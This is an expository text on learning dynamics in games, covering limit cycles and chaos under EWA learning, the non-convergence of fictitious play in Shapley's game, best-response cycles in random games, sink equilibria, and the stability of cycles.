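When the centre is unstable, forgetting keeps players from spiralling out to the edge as they do under exponential weights. It limits their log odds to at most 2β|A|/α when κ = 1. For the players with stakes of 1.25 coins, this limit is 2.5, so neither can play Heads with probability above 0.92 in the long run. They end up circling the centre at a distance, in a pattern called a limit cycle.

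Pangallo and colleagues simulated Matching Pennies with stakes of two coins. With α = 0.7 and β = 1, the players changed strategy abruptly, and a lap near the centre takes 4.4 rounds. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, they changed strategy more smoothly, and the same lap takes about 32 rounds. With α still at 0.01 but β raised to 0.5, the players spent long periods almost certain to play one move, then quickly switched to the other.

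Play can also become chaotic, with tiny differences between two starting points growing until the paths are unrelated. One example is a game in which Column wins 11.8 from Row if both play strategy 1, 1.8 if both play strategy 2, and nothing otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium, both play strategy 1 with probability 0.13. The payoffs are so large that, with κ = β = 1 and both players starting at 1/2, a single round moves Row's probability of playing strategy 1 to 0.007 and Column's to 0.993.

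The 2017 draft uses the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive if play is chaotic, to measure how fast nearby paths separate. With α = 0.7, play settles when β is below about 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.8, play never repeats exactly, but nearby paths hardly separate. Above 0.8, ranges of β that produce chaos alternate with ranges that produce regular cycles. Chaos was more common when payoffs were large and B was not zero, and it never appeared in dominance-solvable games. This chaos does not require the two players to start at exactly the same point, unlike the chaos that exponential weights produces in anticoordination games.

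Even chaotic play in these games roughly follows the cycle of best responses. One objection is that a player who noticed this pattern could predict the opponent's moves and win more often, so players who kept to the cycle would lose or give it up. Pangallo and colleagues reply that predicting an opponent takes effort, and that players who use different forecasting methods against each other can produce complicated dynamics of their own. They cite models in which accurate forecasters coexist with simple learners and the dynamics are still complex. These models show that such cycles can survive in theory, but not that they do so among people.

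### One move at a time

Most of these results leave out the noise that comes from seeing only the opponent's moves. Pangallo and colleagues ran simulations in which players saw a single move each round. Chaotic play looked much the same with this noise, because the players were usually nearly certain to choose a particular move. When play converged to a centre without the noise, adding it made play fluctuate a good deal around that point. In the 2017 draft, chaos persisted when players saw single moves and α was small, but the sharp alternation between chaotic and regular ranges blurred.

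The formulas cover only part of the range of EWA. The game and the rule together have 13 dimensions: eight payoffs, four learning parameters and the choice between noisy and noiseless learning. Pangallo and colleagues derived the stability conditions for δ = 1 and any κ, but for lower δ only when players forget nothing. They used simulations to find what happens when no resting point is stable, including the cycles and chaos. They checked a few other combinations and could explain each from the cases they had solved, but they don't claim that this always works. They also keep each player's parameters fixed, although people may change how they learn as they gain experience.

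The restriction to single moves matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who cooperates because the partner uses Tit for Tat can look just like someone who ignores forgone payoffs. EWA can represent the first kind of player if Tit for Tat is a strategy alongside always cooperating and always defecting, as in a 2011 model by Tobias Galla. The game then has three strategies per player, so it falls outside the four classes.

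## Whether best-response cycles predict learning in larger games

When two players have two strategies each, play cycles if their best responses form a cycle and usually settles otherwise. Most games have more than two strategies. In these larger games, best-response cycles still predict fairly well on average whether play will settle, but they mislead in some games, and the frequencies of play under fictitious play are no longer guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

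### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published the first example of a game in which fictitious play does not converge, even on average. In the usual version, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Row gets a payoff of 1 for matching Column's number, and Column gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the number that follows Row's, with 1 following 3.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
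| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Best responses lead from (1,1) to (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,1) and back to (1,1). In the only equilibrium, both players choose 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each. Suppose both players start with 1 and keep their current strategy when it ties with another.

| Rounds | Row, Column | Length of run | Row's shares of 1, 2 and 3 so far |
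|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00, 0, 0 |
| 2–3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1.00, 0, 0 |
| 4–7 | 2, 2 | 4 | 0.43, 0.57, 0 |
| 8–14 | 2, 3 | 7 | 0.21, 0.79, 0 |
| 15–26 | 3, 3 | 12 | 0.12, 0.42, 0.46 |
| 27–45 | 3, 1 | 19 | 0.07, 0.24, 0.69 |
| 46–74 | 1, 1 | 29 | 0.43, 0.15, 0.42 |
| 75–118 | 1, 2 | 44 | 0.64, 0.09, 0.26 |

In Matching Pennies each run was only one round longer than the last, so a single run mattered less and less to the average. Here the runs grow in proportion to the whole history. To find the long-run growth factor r, take the end of a run at (1,1), when Column is indifferent between 1 and 2. Row has then played 1 as often as 3. Row played 1 in the latest run and in the run five before it, and played 3 in the two runs just before the latest. Earlier laps change both totals in the same proportion, so

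1 + r⁻⁵ = r⁻¹ + r⁻².

The solution above 1 is r ≈ 1.47, so each lap of six runs is about ten times as long as the one before. The share of rounds in which Row has played each number keeps swinging between about 0.13 and 0.59, so Column's beliefs never converge, and neither do Row's.

The players do better on the cycle than at the equilibrium, where each wins a third of the time. On the cycle, one or the other wins every round, and each player's long-run average stays between 0.41 and 0.59.

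*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that fictitious play converges in this game from certain starting points, but these are exceptions. The failure to converge doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. Shapley described his example by the order of the payoffs, and his proof covers every game with the same preference graph.

Ulrich Berger proved that, apart from games with ties, fictitious play converges if one player has only two strategies, so it can fail to converge only if both players have at least three. When one player has two strategies, almost every path ends at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle of four outcomes. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström proved that in a two-player game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the averages of past play can't converge if play keeps to a cycle of more than four outcomes.

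### Cycles in random games

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, asked how often cycles occur and whether they predict what learners do. They let the players take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move, which always ends in a pure equilibrium or a cycle. For each game they counted the strategies per player that belong to cycles, C, and the pure equilibria, n₁. Their predicted rate of non-convergence is

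C/(C + n₁).

A game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle in which each player uses two strategies scores 2/3. The score is a rough estimate of the share of starting points that lead to a cycle.

They then drew 1,000 random games with 20 strategies per player and simulated six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game. The rules were Bush-Mosteller reinforcement learning, fictitious play, replicator dynamics, and three versions of EWA. In one version of EWA players saw the opponent's mixed strategy, in another they saw single moves, and in the third they tried to anticipate an opponent who learns by EWA. For every rule, the score explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in how often learning failed to converge.

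That figure describes groups of games with the same number and length of cycles, so it does not give the exact chance of convergence in a particular game. The learners mostly did not follow the best-response cycles. Their paths were typically chaotic, and they did not always converge even in games without a cycle. The score underestimated how often fictitious play converges, because fictitious play often reaches mixed equilibria. Convergence under one rule coincided with convergence under another only about 60 per cent of the time.

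Part of the error comes from near-ties. If a player's second-best reply has almost the same payoff as the best, a learner with some memory or noise may choose it and leave the cycle. When the researchers set the payoff of every best reply to 1 and all other payoffs to 0, the correlation was close to perfect for all the learning rules except fictitious play.

For independent payoffs, the shares can be calculated without simulation. The first two rows below come from applying their counting formula to small games.

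| Strategies per player | Games with no pure equilibrium | Games with a cycle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 24% | 23% |
| 30 | 36% | 84% | 70% |

The first row gives the share of discoordination games. When players' interests conflict more, cycles matter in smaller games. With ten strategies each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7 per cent of games have no cycle.

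In *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) calculated how many cycles to expect when both players have n strategies. A cycle in which each player uses ℓ strategies requires 2ℓ specific best responses, each of which has probability 1/n. There are about n²ˡ/ℓ possible cycles of this length, so on average 1/ℓ of them occur. Cycles much longer than √n are rare, and the expected number of all cycles is about ½ ln n, counting a pure equilibrium as the shortest cycle, which comes to only about seven when each player has a million strategies.

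These few cycles take up a growing share of the game because they are long. Cycles of each length contribute about one strategy per player to C, up to lengths of order √n, while the expected number of pure equilibria stays at one.

| Payoffs | Pure equilibria expected, n = 2 | Pure equilibria expected, n = 10 | Longer cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical for both players | 1.33 | 5.3 | none |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | about 1/ℓ of each length |
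| Zero-sum | 0.67 | 0.0001 | about 1/ℓ of each length |

In large games, then, direct opposition hardly changes the number of cycles. It removes the pure equilibria that learners could otherwise have reached.

Both studies use games with random payoffs, but the rules of real markets and elections aren't random. Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach to Robert May's work on ecosystems. May found that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, which raised the question of how real ones differ. If most real games turn out to have no cycles, that would likewise need an explanation.

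### Where best-response cycles mislead

Take a zero-sum game in which Row receives these payoffs and Column pays them:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Row plays 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row plays 3 | −3 | −1 | 3 |

(2,2) is the only equilibrium. The four corners form a best-response cycle, a game of Matching Pennies for stakes of 3, so the score is 2/3. Yet fictitious play converges to (2,2) from every start. If Column cycles between 1 and 3, using each equally often, Row earns an average of 0 from strategy 1 or 3 and 1 from strategy 2. A player who responds to averages therefore leaves the cycle, but a player who responds only to the last move stays in it.

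Biggar and Shames use a game of this type to argue that the preference graph, which also includes improvements that are not best responses, is a better guide than best responses alone. In the graph, arrows lead from each corner to (2,2).

Learning can also cycle in a game that has no best-response cycle. In Foster and Young's coordination game, which has nine strategies per player, fictitious play follows a cycle of 18 outcomes from some starting points. Each step improves the moving player's payoff against the opponent's current move, but no step is the best response to that move. The preference graph therefore contains this cycle, though arrows also lead out of it to a pure equilibrium.

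### The two-by-two games inside larger ones

Choosing two strategies for each player in a larger game gives a two-by-two subgame. Biggar and Shames proved that unless a game is dominance-solvable, every strategy that survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies belongs to a subgame with the graph of Matching Pennies or of Coordination. (Coordination again includes anticoordination games, and if the game has ties, the subgame may have them too.) So if every two-by-two subgame has a dominated strategy, the whole game is dominance-solvable.

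Suppose no strategy is dominated and there are no ties. Take any strategy h of Column's, and let v be Row's best reply to h and w the worst. Since v does not dominate w, Column has another strategy, k, against which Row prefers w to v.

Now suppose h belongs to no subgame of either kind. Whenever Row ranks two strategies one way against h and the other way against k, Column must have the same preference between h and k against both of Row's strategies, because otherwise the four outcomes would form Matching Pennies or Coordination. Column therefore has the same preference against v as against w, say for h.

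Any other strategy s of Row's ranks between w and v against h. If s is worse than w against k, then s and w have changed places. If s is better than w against k, it is therefore also better than v, so s and v have changed places. In both cases Column prefers h against s too, so h dominates k, which contradicts the assumption that no strategy is dominated. If Column prefers k against v and w, the same steps show that k dominates h.

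The theorem shows where the difficulty in a game comes from, but not how learners behave in the whole game. Shapley's game is the clearest example. Its ties disappear if both players get −1 instead of 0 at the three outcomes where neither wins. Six of its nine two-by-two subgames then have a dominated strategy and the other three are coordination games, so none is a discoordination game. Learners would settle in each of these subgames, but they cycle forever in the whole game.

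The reverse also happens, as in the zero-sum game with four corners above, which contains Matching Pennies although learners end at a pure equilibrium.

### Sink equilibria

A sink equilibrium is a set of outcomes in the preference graph that no arrow leaves and within which arrows lead, directly or through other outcomes, from each outcome to every other. Every game has at least one. A pure equilibrium without ties is a single-outcome sink equilibrium, so the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove have two each. In Matching Pennies all four outcomes form one sink equilibrium, and in Shapley's game without ties the six outcomes of the cycle form one. At the mixed equilibrium of Shapley's game, a third of play falls on the three outcomes outside the sink equilibrium.

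Two players who improve their payoffs one at a time, in random order, always end up in a sink equilibrium. Replicator dynamics are harder to predict because they also depend on the size of the payoffs. The natural prediction for them is an attractor, a minimal set of strategies that draws in every path starting close enough to it. Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one and that each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor, which would have let us count the attractors from the graph.

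Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, showed that the conjecture is false. The reason is easiest to see with three players, each of whom gets 1 if an odd number of them play strategy 1 and 0 otherwise. From the outcome where nobody plays strategy 1, every arrow leads to an outcome where exactly one player does, and no arrow leaves that. But if all three start with the same small probability w of playing strategy 1, replicator dynamics are

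dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The right-hand side is never negative, so w rises to 1/2. Any push beyond 1/2, however small, then takes all three players to strategy 1. Replicator dynamics can connect two outcomes that no path of arrows connects, because the players change strategy at the same time. Biggar and Papadimitriou embedded this game in a larger one and obtained two sink equilibria that cannot have separate attractors.

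In the two-player counterexample, one of the two sink equilibria contains an outcome of a coordination subgame where either player would gain by switching alone. From there, play can follow the line into the saddle, as in the Stag Hunt. The saddle puts weight on an outcome outside the sink equilibrium, and in the larger game one player has a third strategy with a higher payoff at the saddle. Play can then move to a second mixed point, a third, and finally an outcome in the other sink equilibrium. Any attractor that contains the first sink equilibrium must therefore contain the second, and the game has only one attractor.

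The construction needs suitable payoffs, so the graph alone does not settle the number of attractors.

How much this matters for actual learners is less clear, because an attractor has to draw in every nearby path, however unusual. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game with two strategies for Row and three for Column, one of which is dominated. The dominated strategy disappears from every fully mixed start, but the only attractor is the whole strategy space, because arrows connect all six outcomes.

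They also found a condition under which a sink equilibrium in a two-player game does determine an attractor. In every two-by-two subgame with exactly three outcomes in the sink equilibrium, the payoff gains along arrows into the corner opposite the fourth outcome must be at least as large as those along arrows out of it. A computer can check this condition quickly, and every zero-sum game satisfies it.

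### Which cycles are stable

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for whether play that starts near a cycle keeps following it. They keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned. Under continuous fictitious play, these totals change at a constant rate until a player switches, so each stretch between switches multiplies the totals by a matrix. The product of the matrices for one lap of the cycle shows how the totals change from lap to lap.

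If the cycle is stable, this product has one real eigenvalue that is greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others. The corresponding totals must also make play visit the outcomes in the right order and spend a positive time at each. In Shapley's game, this eigenvalue is the growth factor per lap, about 9.9. In Matching Pennies, the totals return to their old values after a lap, so no loop attracts nearby paths.

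The same test works for replicator dynamics, because a cycle is stable under one process exactly when it is stable under the other. Far out on the cycle, players under replicator dynamics are almost certain to play their best response to past play, so the two processes become nearly the same. Biggar and Papadimitriou also proved that a cycle that forms a sink equilibrium is an attractor of the replicator dynamics whatever the payoffs.

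If arrows lead out of a cycle, its stability can depend on the payoffs, as a family of games studied in *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) shows. These games change Shapley's game so that Row gets β instead of 0 for choosing the number after Column's, and Column gets −β instead of 0 for matching Row. The best responses and the whole preference graph are the same for every β between 0 and 1. Yet *Fictitious Play in 3×3 games* (2009) reports that Shapley's cycle attracts nearby play only up to a first threshold of β. Above a second, higher threshold, play can settle into a different cycle: (1,3), (1,2), (3,2), (3,1), (2,1), (2,3). Each time Row switches on this cycle, the new strategy gives Row β against Column's current move, although another would give 1. The best-response cycle is still Shapley's, so it predicts the wrong outcomes.

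The test checks a cycle that someone has already found. A large game has a vast number of possible cycles, and no one knows whether there is a fast way to find the stable ones. Biggar and Papadimitriou conjecture that in two-player games the players always take turns switching strategies on a stable cycle, which would narrow the search.
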